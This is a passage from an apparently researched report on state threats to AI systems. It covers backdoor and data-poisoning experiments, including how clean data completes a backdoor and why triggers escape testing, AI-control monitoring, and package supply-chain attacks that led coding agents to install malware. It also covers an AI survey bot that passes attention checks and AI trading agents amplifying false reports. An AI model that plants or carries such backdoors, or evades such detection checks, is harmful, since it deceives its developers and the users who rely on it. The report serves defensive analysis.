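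Defenders can also argue that outsiders can inspect open weights. This is useful, since it let CrowdStrike rule out interference from DeepSeek's servers and let Hirundo change Qwen3-Coder and repeat its tests. A company that rents access to a closed American model can do neither. But weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them like a program. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which come with their code and training data. Without the training data, an inspector can't look for examples that pair a trigger with bad answers.

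Openness also makes models easier to alter. According to Bot Mutiny, testers cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Somebody could also upload a copy with a backdoor, so users who trust the original developer should check that they have downloaded the original files.

### Searching for a trigger

Banerjee and Aarne divide the methods for checking a model into black-box tests of its answers and white-box analysis of its weights. They consider both underdeveloped.

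CrowdStrike and Hirundo ran black-box tests in which they changed one phrase, kept everything else the same, and compared the answers. This works well if the tester can guess the trigger. It was natural to try "Tibet" on a Chinese model, but nobody would guess a random string or the name of a variable in a private program.

Small effects also take many tests to find. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in insecure answers from 19% to 27% takes about 400 answers for each version of the prompt, while detecting a rise to 21% takes about 6,300. A patient saboteur could choose a rate so low that searching hundreds of possible triggers would take a very large number of tests. Rare behaviour is also hard to find. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 calls, a tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

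White-box methods can make the search more efficient. Software can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a suspicious output, instead of trying phrases at random. It can also look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. The first approach requires some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like. A fixed message is easier to anticipate than subtle security flaws, which can take thousands of forms. Both approaches require the weights, so outsiders can use them on Qwen but not on a closed model.

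An evaluator can also test whether prompts similar to the trigger set off the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that such prompts sometimes do. They trained a model on a mixture of ordinary answers and answers that cheated on simple tasks, and gave the cheating ones a particular system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time, although its training data contained no such answers. Under a similar prompt that it had never seen, it did so about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the model without this training. But in another of their experiments, where the trigger was the name Michael, prompts with other names had no effect.

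### When clean data completes the backdoor

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own can create a backdoor when a developer adds clean data. This is a problem for companies that check training data before using it.

In one experiment, researchers told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

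The extra training time did not cause the German answers. A model trained for just as long on the poisoned lists alone gave none, and with 20 times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of answers were in German. The name was essential, because the model gave no German answers when the researchers removed all names from the data.

The effect of number lists on a model's language is strange, and it depends on the fact that the same model wrote the lists and learned from them. The effect of clean data doesn't depend on this. Clarke and colleagues found it with other material too:

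| Poisoned data | Clean data | Behaviour with the trigger, poison only | Behaviour with the trigger, after adding clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists by a model told to answer in German | Number lists by the ordinary model | 0% German answers | 72% |
| Obsolete bird names from a book of 1838 | Names from the same book still in use | 8.1% of answers in a 19th-century persona | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task, under a prompt that invites cheating | The model's own answers under a normal prompt | 6.7% harmful answers | 15.7% |
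| Images of the digits 0–4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The same digits without the patch, labelled correctly | 9.8% of other digits with the patch read as 7 | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues think clean data helps the model learn what the poisoned examples have in common. Every poisoned list includes both a number task and the name Michael, so either could explain the German-influenced numbers. Without clean lists, the model links these numbers to the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't trigger the hidden behaviour because it contains no number task. Clean lists include the task without the German-influenced numbers, so the model links the numbers to the name instead.

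They express this in a simple formula, in which L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. This is close to the 72% in the German experiment, but the constants were chosen to illustrate the idea, so the match doesn't confirm it.

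A state could exploit this by supplying one of many batches of data. A cautious developer might train a small test model on the batch, find nothing wrong, and add the batch to clean data of the same kind, which would complete the backdoor. The state would need to predict that clean data fairly well, because the German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. The attack also needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

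Clarke and colleagues did all this in the laboratory, with two small language models and an image classifier, and they didn't test pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the amount of clean data made little difference to a backdoor's success. It is therefore too early to assume that Clarke and colleagues' results would hold for a leading company's training.

As a precaution, developers can still test the finished model as well as each batch of data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal where an example came from, such as a template that only one supplier uses, since any such feature could become a trigger. They haven't tested whether this works.

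Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies also plan for backdoors that no test finds. Their approach, which they call AI control, is to monitor a model while it works and block harmful actions as they happen. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempted upload this way, without anyone having to know why the model attempted it.

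## Attacks through software packages and coding agents

Attackers can tamper with the software around a model without changing the model itself. That software runs with whatever access the victim's computer has, whereas a backdoored model can do harm only through what it writes or does. Security companies have documented several attacks of this kind on software by North Korean hackers in 2025 and 2026. The hackers appear to have wanted money and access keys.

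### Why one account matters so much

A software package is ready-made code for a common job, such as handling dates. Programmers download packages from public registries, mainly npm for the language JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages usually depend on other packages, so a small program may rely on hundreds that its author has never heard of.

A software package's maintainer, often a volunteer, publishes new versions, which many projects accept automatically. On npm, a package can run a script as soon as a computer installs it. An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can therefore run code on every machine that updates before anyone notices. Attackers did this to two popular npm packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate that the attack affected roughly one in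 ten cloud environments within two hours.

AI developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold keys to paid models, cloud servers and company data. Coding agents increase the risk because they choose and install packages quickly, sometimes without anyone checking. They can also recommend packages that don't exist. AWS warns that an attacker can publish a malicious package under an invented name and wait for an agent or developer to install it.

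### PromptMink

The campaign that most resembles manipulation of an AI system began in September 2025. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 malicious or bait packages over seven months. ReversingLabs named the malware PromptMink.

The attackers published bait packages that offered working tools for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malware, but depended on other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait packages depend on it, so the bait could keep its good reputation.

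At least two AI agents used one of the bait packages. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency with the package. In February somebody building an automated trading program accepted a change co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, which added the same package. The program then ran the malware, which exposed the wallets of the program's users. Pezo doesn't report how much money, if any, the attackers took.

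Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages whose documentation boasted about their performance. An attacker can also test such documentation on a coding agent before publishing it, which is hard with human victims. This is plausible, but boastful documentation appeals to people too, and a language model apparently wrote much of the material, which could explain its style. Two examples are too few to show that the packages fooled agents more often than people.

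Pezo writes that the evidence "strongly suggest[s]" that the North Korean group Famous Chollima was responsible. Some of the evidence is weak on its own, since many programmers use the same web host and many criminals want cryptocurrency. The way the attackers organised their servers is more distinctive, and the packages overlap with other campaigns that researchers have attributed to North Korea.

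### The axios compromise

The axios library helps JavaScript programs fetch data over the web. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week.

The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the package's lead maintainer, who described the episode in an account that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. They posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting with what seemed to be several colleagues. During the meeting, a message appeared saying that some software was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and npm account.

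The attackers published a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 and another about 40 minutes later. Users soon reported the problem, but the attackers used the hijacked account to delete the reports. A second maintainer couldn't shut the attackers out because the hijacked account had higher permissions, according to Datadog Security Labs. That maintainer contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

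At the usual rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded axios about 1.7 million times in those three hours. Most of those downloads were probably of older, safe versions, and one company's build system may download the same package many times a day. The number of confirmed infections is much smaller, though nobody has published a total. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and found at least 135 infected systems among its own customers.

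The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong. Larsen and colleagues at Google blame a group they call UNC1069, because the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before and the attackers' server had connections to its earlier operations. Microsoft (2026) blames Sapphire Sleet, its name for a group that overlaps with UNC1069. One piece of Microsoft's evidence, that the attackers rented a server from a company the group often uses, is weak on its own.

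In July 2026 AWS linked the axios attack to the earlier ones on debug, chalk and a little-used package called typo-crypto. It attributed them to the same North Korean group, but with only medium confidence. AWS thinks the March 2025 attack on typo-crypto was a rehearsal.

### Mastra

Unlike axios, Mastra is a framework for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026 attackers used a former contributor's npm account to publish malicious versions of nearly every Mastra package. The contributor had been inactive for 16 months, but Mastra had never removed the account's publishing rights. Phoenix Security's *easy-day-js / EASY_DAY_JS_MASTRA_2026* points out that npm doesn't withdraw these rights from idle accounts.

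The supply chain attack on Mastra compromised more than a hundred npm packages. Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* puts their combined downloads at over 30 million a month. Cybersecurity Help's *Over 140 Mastra npm packages compromised in supply chain attack* reports 144 malicious versions in 88 minutes, SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141 packages in 45 minutes, and Mastra itself counted 116. Penligent explains that the figures differ because some investigators counted packages and others counted versions, and because they looked at different times.

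The malware checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, copied browsing histories and let the attackers send further commands. On some machines, the attackers installed a second program that gave them lasting control.

Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence two days later. The group had used the second program, and the servers behind it, in earlier campaigns. According to published details, the axios and Mastra malware also both identified themselves to their servers as Internet Explorer 8, a browser from 2009, and hid under the name "MicrosoftUpdate". Google had published these details in March, so an imitator could have copied them, but reusing the group's servers would have been much harder.

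### LiteLLM and a criminal group

A week before the axios attack, somebody carried out a similar attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. It is downloaded around 97 million times a month, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. Two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were designed to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

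LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its own software for security problems. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier. Larsen and colleagues identify the attackers as a group called TeamPCP and describe its aim as extortion, but do not link the group to a government.

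For AI developers, LiteLLM was arguably a more serious target than axios, and its attackers were apparently ordinary criminals. The two attacks used such similar methods that a poisoned package alone does not indicate state involvement. To identify the attackers, investigators have to trace the malware to earlier code and examine the servers it contacts.

| Case | Attributed to | Stated confidence | What the attackers sought | Known change to an AI system's output |
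|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMink | Famous Chollima, North Korea | Evidence "strongly suggest[s]" it | Wallet keys, passwords and source code | Yes, agents chose the bait packages |
| axios | UNC1069 or Sapphire Sleet, North Korea | Medium from AWS, none stated by Google or Microsoft | Remote control of computers, probably for money | No |
| Mastra | Sapphire Sleet, North Korea | High | Cryptocurrency wallets and remote control | No |
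| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP, a criminal group | None stated | Access keys, for extortion | No |

### A coding agent deceived about its work

A state can also mislead a coding agent directly, without planting a package. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The spies deceived the agent about the purpose of its work. They manipulated an American AI system, but only to attack others with it. Anthropic's account rests on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

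### From stolen keys to a changed model

These cases show beyond reasonable doubt that state-linked hackers got malicious code into software that AI developers use, and into at least one program that an AI agent helped to write. The attacks put malware on computers, not false material in a model's training data. None of the reports on the North Korean cases describes an attempt to alter a model or shut down a service.

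Altering a model would take several more steps. The infected computer would have to belong to someone who can change training data or weights. Most stolen keys wouldn't be enough, because a key for sending questions to a commercial model doesn't let the attacker change the model. The attacker would then have to make a change that survived the company's tests, and the company would have to release the altered model before discovering the break-in. But if a poisoned package did reach someone with the right access, a state could gain the inside access that Banerjee and Aarne consider necessary for the most precise attacks without having to recruit a spy.

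Software like LiteLLM offers a shorter route, since it passes questions to the models and returns their answers. Malicious code there could in principle change the answers without altering any model. The March attackers put their code in the part of LiteLLM that handles these questions and answers, but used it to steal keys.

Disrupting a service might be easier than altering a model, because attackers can switch off servers or delete data if they have a key with administrator powers. They would have to use the key before the company cancelled it, and good backups would limit the damage. A state planning for a crisis would also have to stay hidden for months, whereas a thief can profit within hours. North Korea's hackers have so far behaved like thieves, and a later section covers what they steal. Another government could buy the same access and might use it to disrupt services instead. Larsen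 and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets may be in circulation after the attacks of March 2026.

### Pinning, signing and restricting agents

The easiest defence is version pinning, which means installing one exact version of a package until somebody decides to change it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, used pinned packages, and its users escaped the March attack. Developers have to pin indirect dependencies too, because many victims installed the poisoned package only because another package required it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing updates.

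Waiting a few days before installing any new version would have avoided both the axios attack and the March attack on LiteLLM, because the malicious versions were available for less than three hours. Security companies scan new releases, so they would still find the malware if every user waited. But a short wait wouldn't have helped against PromptMink, because one of its malicious packages appeared in October 2025 and was still receiving new versions in late March 2026.

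Package signing lets a user check where a package came from. A related record, called provenance, shows that a project's usual automated system built it. The malicious axios and Mastra versions lacked the usual provenance because the attackers published them by hand. A computer set to reject packages without provenance would have refused them, but few computers check for it. VentureBeat writes that axios had adopted every defence the security community recommended, and the attackers bypassed its normal release system.

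Signing does not protect users if an attacker controls the system that builds and signs the releases. After the March attack, LiteLLM set out to add provenance to its releases. On 21 October 2026, its own system built, signed and published a malicious version, as LiteLLM acknowledged. Because the signature was genuine, checking it would have made users more confident that the version was safe.

Blocking installation scripts is also only a partial defence. It would have stopped the malware in axios and Mastra from starting automatically, but in July 2026 Microsoft (2026) found an attack on AsyncAPI, a group of npm packages, in which the malware started only when a program loaded the package.

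Coding agents need limits of their own. A company can let an agent install only packages from an approved list, or require a person to approve anything new. Pezo suggests connecting agents to ReversingLabs' database of known malicious packages. That would help with packages already caught, but the attackers behind PromptMink replaced those within hours. AI reviewers aren't a complete solution either. AWS expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to make these reviewers approve them.

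A more reliable defence is probably to assume that an agent will eventually install malware and to keep valuable keys out of its reach. Larsen and colleagues recommend isolating the computers or containers where developers work and not leaving keys in plain text. If an agent writes code in an isolated container with no keys, malware has little to steal. This works less well once the finished program is running. The trading program that Claude helped to write needed access to its users' wallets, so its packages needed checking before anyone gave it real money.

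## False public opinion fed to systems that measure it

Governments, parties and companies use software to gauge public opinion by sorting social media posts, summarising comments on proposed rules and analysing survey answers. A state can feed this software false opinions without breaking into it, because anyone can write a post and almost anyone can sign up to answer surveys. Calculations suggest that a few dozen fake answers could reverse the result of a close opinion poll, but there is little evidence that a state has tried this.

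### From a post to a decision

Suppose a government wants to know how people feel about a new fuel tax. Its software collects posts that mention the tax, and a model classifies each one as hostile, neutral or supportive. The software then calculates that 40% of the posts are hostile, and a minister considers that figure when deciding whether to go ahead.

Fake posts usually enter at the first step, because the software collects posts without checking who wrote them. The classifier can correctly label every fake post as hostile, and the total will still overstate public hostility. If a language model writes the summary, a single post might do more damage by including a hidden instruction to describe the public as furious.

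If 4,000 of 10,000 posts are hostile, adding 2,000 fake hostile ones makes 6,000 out of 12,000, or 50%. In general, raising the hostile share of N posts from p to s takes this many fakes:

f = N(s − p) / (1 − s)

Reaching 60% would take 5,000 fakes and reaching 75% would take 14,000, so large shifts soon require more fake posts than real ones.

Fewer fake answers are needed to change the leader in a close poll. Suppose 735 of 1,500 people (49%) support one candidate and 765 (51%) support the other. Adding 31 fake answers for the first candidate puts that candidate ahead, 766 to 765. But a two-point lead in a poll of this size is well within the margin of error, so a careful reader would have called the race a tie both before and after.

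Both examples assume that every answer counts equally and that nobody removes the fakes. Pollsters filter out suspicious answers, which makes the attack harder. They also give more weight to answers from groups with too few respondents, which could help an attacker, because a fake respondent can claim to belong to such a group.

*Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, rates using AI to analyse survey data as high-risk and says it is already common. Researchers can read through a questionnaire that AI drafted, but reconstructing how AI processed thousands of answers is much harder.

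### An AI survey respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the journal PNAS in November 2025, describes an AI system that Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built to answer online surveys. One part reads the survey page and enters answers with human-like mouse movements, pauses and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, plays a person of a given age, income, education and political party, and keeps a record of its earlier answers.

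Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch bots and careless people. Westwood's system passed these checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. But it correctly named about 75% of US state capitals, a score high enough to raise suspicion.

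The 99.8% applies only to the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood generated them without the part of the system that moves the mouse and types, so the trials don't show whether a survey company could have caught it by monitoring its behaviour on the page.

One extra sentence in the instructions slanted the answers. The system normally named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but this fell to 11.7% when it was told never to answer negatively about China. When told to favour the Republicans, it chose their 2028 presidential candidate 97.3% of the time, up from 38.3%. It still reported its assigned party affiliation, so a pollster checking the mix of parties in the sample would have noticed nothing odd.

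Westwood then calculated how many fake responses, all favouring one candidate, would have changed who was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and 10 to 52 fakes would have been enough. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. That second range appears to use the margin for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take roughly 90 to 135 fakes, which is still small compared with the average sample.

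Combining polls gives only limited protection against fake responses. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls of 1,500 people, adding fewer than 30 fake responses to each of five polls made a narrow lead look like a tie.

Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete, so 52 would cost $2.60. That leaves out the harder part of the attack, which is getting accounts that a survey company accepts and then selects for the right poll. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit people from randomly chosen phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

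### Whether fakes reach real polls

Survey researchers replied that completing a survey is much easier than remaining in a panel, the pool of people a company surveys repeatedly. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track members' devices and past behaviour and look for accounts that act alike. PNAS rejected their letter in May 2026. One of the five signatories works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

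Westwood released the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code. This is only partly accurate, but the complaint has some merit because outsiders would need those scripts to test whether a panel would detect the system.

Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee, adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that cheating pays badly, because good platforms allow one account per person and ban anyone they catch. This is a good argument that criminals won't bother, but it doesn't rule out states, which don't need to make a profit.

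Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon and colleagues have since tested for AI respondents in real survey data. They first checked Prolific's detection tool on surveys completed by five AI agents and by people. It caught all 125 of the agents' surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. They then examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. They also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers probably came from older, non-AI scripts, because they were poor, while chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

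This is the best evidence so far that AI respondents are rare, but Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Four of the five agents were ordinary commercial products and Prolific's engineers built the fifth, so the test doesn't show how the tool would perform against an opponent trying to beat it.

Even a rate below 1% could matter in a very close race. In a poll of 1,599 people, 1% is 16 answers, enough to flip the closest of Westwood's seven polls if all 16 favoured the same side. But people who cheat for money have no reason to favour one side, so the current rate probably does little harm to election polls.

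In April 2025 the Bible Society reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. It withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The case shows that false answers can get past a major pollster and into the news, though it isn't evidence of a state operation.

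People also use chatbots to help answer surveys. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI for open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that such answers look human but can carry the model's distortions. If state media slant a chatbot's answers, as Waight and colleagues argue, some of that slant could reach surveys without any fake respondents, though this is speculative.

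### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US communications regulator, the FCC, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

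| Who submitted them | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hired for a campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old student using automated software | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. The firms it hired were supposed to recruit real supporters but made up comments under real people's names, in one case using details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

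Even software that classified these comments perfectly would have been a poor measure of public opinion, because the fakes outnumbered the real comments by more than four to one. Checking that the names belonged to real people wouldn't have helped much, since many of the fake comments used real people's names.

The investigation did not link any of this to a government. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, many of the unexplained comments gave addresses outside the United States. These addresses are weak evidence of foreign involvement, because anyone who invents a name can also invent an address.

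It is also unclear whether the comments changed anything. According to internal documents that Arbel quotes, the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The comments were therefore meant to help justify the repeal, and they could do that even if nobody believed the count.

### False consensus on social media

The student's comments came from one program, and older bots are often easy to spot because they repeat the same text. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in Science, warns that groups of AI agents could avoid this repetition. One operator could run thousands of personas that write differently, post at different times and learn from people's reactions. Their apparent agreement would make a minority view look like the majority's.

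The article is mainly about people who change their views because everyone else seems to agree, but its argument applies to software too. A large number of opinions is informative only if people formed them independently. If one operator runs a thousand personas, a program that counts posts would record a thousand opinions instead of one.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a risk they have not measured, and they acknowledge that past campaigns often achieved little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted Twitter users in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

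Posts that few people read could still distort a measure of public opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Most of the posts got little or no reaction, so they probably persuaded few people. But a monitoring program that gave every post equal weight would, if it collected them, have counted them the same as posts by real Americans. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts there were, or whether anyone's monitoring software collected them.

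### Measuring opinion to target people

A state may also measure foreign opinion to decide whom to influence. This is not manipulation of an AI system, because the state wants the measurement to be accurate. Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe such work. Benson and Goldstein's team found the files, and their *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) explains that the company collects social media data, builds profiles of people, and uses AI personas to engage and manipulate them.

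In one report, GoLaxy tracked 634,448 online items about Taiwan in one week before its January 2024 elections, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). In another project, the company planned to sort people named in Taiwanese news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral ones. In a third, it planned at least 100 virtual personas that could speak to the target audience in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English.

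In the files, GoLaxy's clients include a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). The accounts that researchers have identified fall well short of the company's plans. Ohlberg writes in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) that they are at an early stage and that people still run most such systems in China.

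If GoLaxy's personas posted widely, they would also distort anyone else's measurement of Taiwanese opinion, even if that wasn't the aim. China may have the same problem at home. Ohlberg describes Chinese officials paying companies to monitor public opinion and using organised commenters to steer it. Unless the monitoring software can recognise those commenters, its results partly reflect posts the officials arranged themselves.

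None of these investigations found a state that had corrupted an opinion-analysis system. The Chinese campaigns tried to influence people, and any effect on monitoring software would have been a by-product. A state could have corrupted such a system unnoticed, since the owner may never find out that it counted fake posts as real opinion. But so far the evidence for this threat consists of experiments, calculations and a domestic lobbying campaign.

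### What a decision-maker can check

A minister can first ask how many fake posts would change the conclusion. If 31 would be enough, the result is too fragile to rely on, even if nobody has tampered with it. If it would take 14,000, the minister can then ask how many accounts wrote the posts and when those accounts were created. Counting each account only once would stop a single busy account from dominating the result, but not a large network of accounts.

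The most useful question to ask about a poll is how the company found its respondents. Westwood suggests also asking how often the company confirms its members' identities, how many surveys members may take, and whether they are where they claim to be. Relying on a company that won't answer these questions is a risk.

Comparing a surprising result with a survey that used a different method can reveal an error even when nobody can identify the fake responses. The Bible Society reported a rise in churchgoing among young people, but Pew Research Center noted that in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024.

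A regulator could contact a random sample of commenters and ask whether they wrote the comments in their names. More than 80% of the comments in 2017 were fake, so a sample of 100 would probably have exposed the problem. The regulator could also judge comments by their arguments and evidence, so that sending the same point a million times would gain nothing.

Westwood warns that puzzles hard enough to stop an AI system would also exclude people with less education or weaker English, and that identity checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects. A poll that loses those people would misrepresent the public even if it kept out every fake respondent.

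## False signals sent to financial markets

Some trading software measures the mood of news and social media posts, as opinion-tracking software does, but it can also buy or sell before anyone checks the result. False reports briefly lowered American stock prices in 2013 and 2023. Nobody has shown how much of the selling was automatic in either case, and no public evidence confirms that a state has deliberately deceived trading software.

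### From a headline to an order

Suppose a fund's trading program follows a mining company and receives the headline "Police arrest chief executive". An older program gives the headline a score, perhaps −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, averages it with the scores of other headlines and posts, and sells if the average is low enough. A newer one sends the headline to a language model, along with recent prices and the number of shares the fund holds. The model returns an order, such as "sell 300 shares", which the program passes to a broker.

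Neither program has to confirm that the arrest happened. Most language-model systems that score news in this way don't adjust for the quality of the source, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026). Many other programs trade on prices alone. A false report can still affect them by leading others to sell, which lowers the price.

If traders disagree about a report of bad news, those who doubt it buy from those who believe it, and the price falls less. AI agents may disagree less than people do, since many read the same feeds and run on the same few models. Ordinary investors now use AI agents too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a report by the American broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026.

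### How a fall feeds on itself

A false report can set off a loop:

1. The report appears, and programs that read news send orders to sell.
2. Their orders use up the best offers from buyers, so the price falls.
3. Programs that watch prices sell because of the fall. So do stop-loss orders, which investors leave with a broker to sell automatically at a set price.
4. The firms that normally stand ready to buy become cautious and offer to buy less, so each new sale moves the price further.
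5. Somebody denies the report, or enough buyers decide that the shares are cheap, and the price recovers.

The later steps can happen without a false report. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The leading explanation is that the fall began with one large seller's trading program.

Wang and Saxena simulated this loop for a single stock worth $100. Each AI agent held 300 shares and acted every four minutes, copying decisions that the researchers had collected from three 2026 models. An attacker then posted an unsourced report that the US market regulator was investigating the company. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek V4 Flash, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

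The simulated market also had traders who knew the stock's true value. They bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. If everyone else sells q shares a second, the price stops falling when these traders buy just as fast:

fall in dollars = q / 80

Someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents holds the same 120,000 shares in total, but the agents that see the report hold about 112,000 of them and sell within four minutes. They sell about 467 shares a second, which should lower the price by $5.80. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, partly because each agent sold all its shares in one order and partly because trading became thinner as the price moved.

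The simulated stock was easy to move, since a sale of $12 million lowered its price by 2.6%. A stock ten times harder to move needed about ten times as many agents to crash. When the agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. On the other hand, the simulated buyers always knew the report was false. Real buyers might wait for a denial, and the price could fall further while they waited. The simulation is reasonable evidence that AI agents could crash a thinly traded stock, but weak evidence about the whole market.

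### The false reports of 2013 and 2023

Just after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Hackers from the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had hijacked the account. The S&P 500 index fell by about 1%, and its companies lost an estimated $136 billion in market value. AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

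Prices fell within 60 seconds according to *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022), but within three minutes according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The speed suggests that software did some of the selling, though a human trader could also read a tweet and sell within three minutes. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Some of the software that sold may have reacted only to the falling price, without reading the tweet.

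The Syrian Electronic Army used an account with a large human audience, so the hoax is not evidence that the group meant to target trading programs. It is also unclear how far the Syrian government directed the group. The $136 billion fall in value was temporary, but people who sold at the bottom took lasting losses, while those who bought from them gained.

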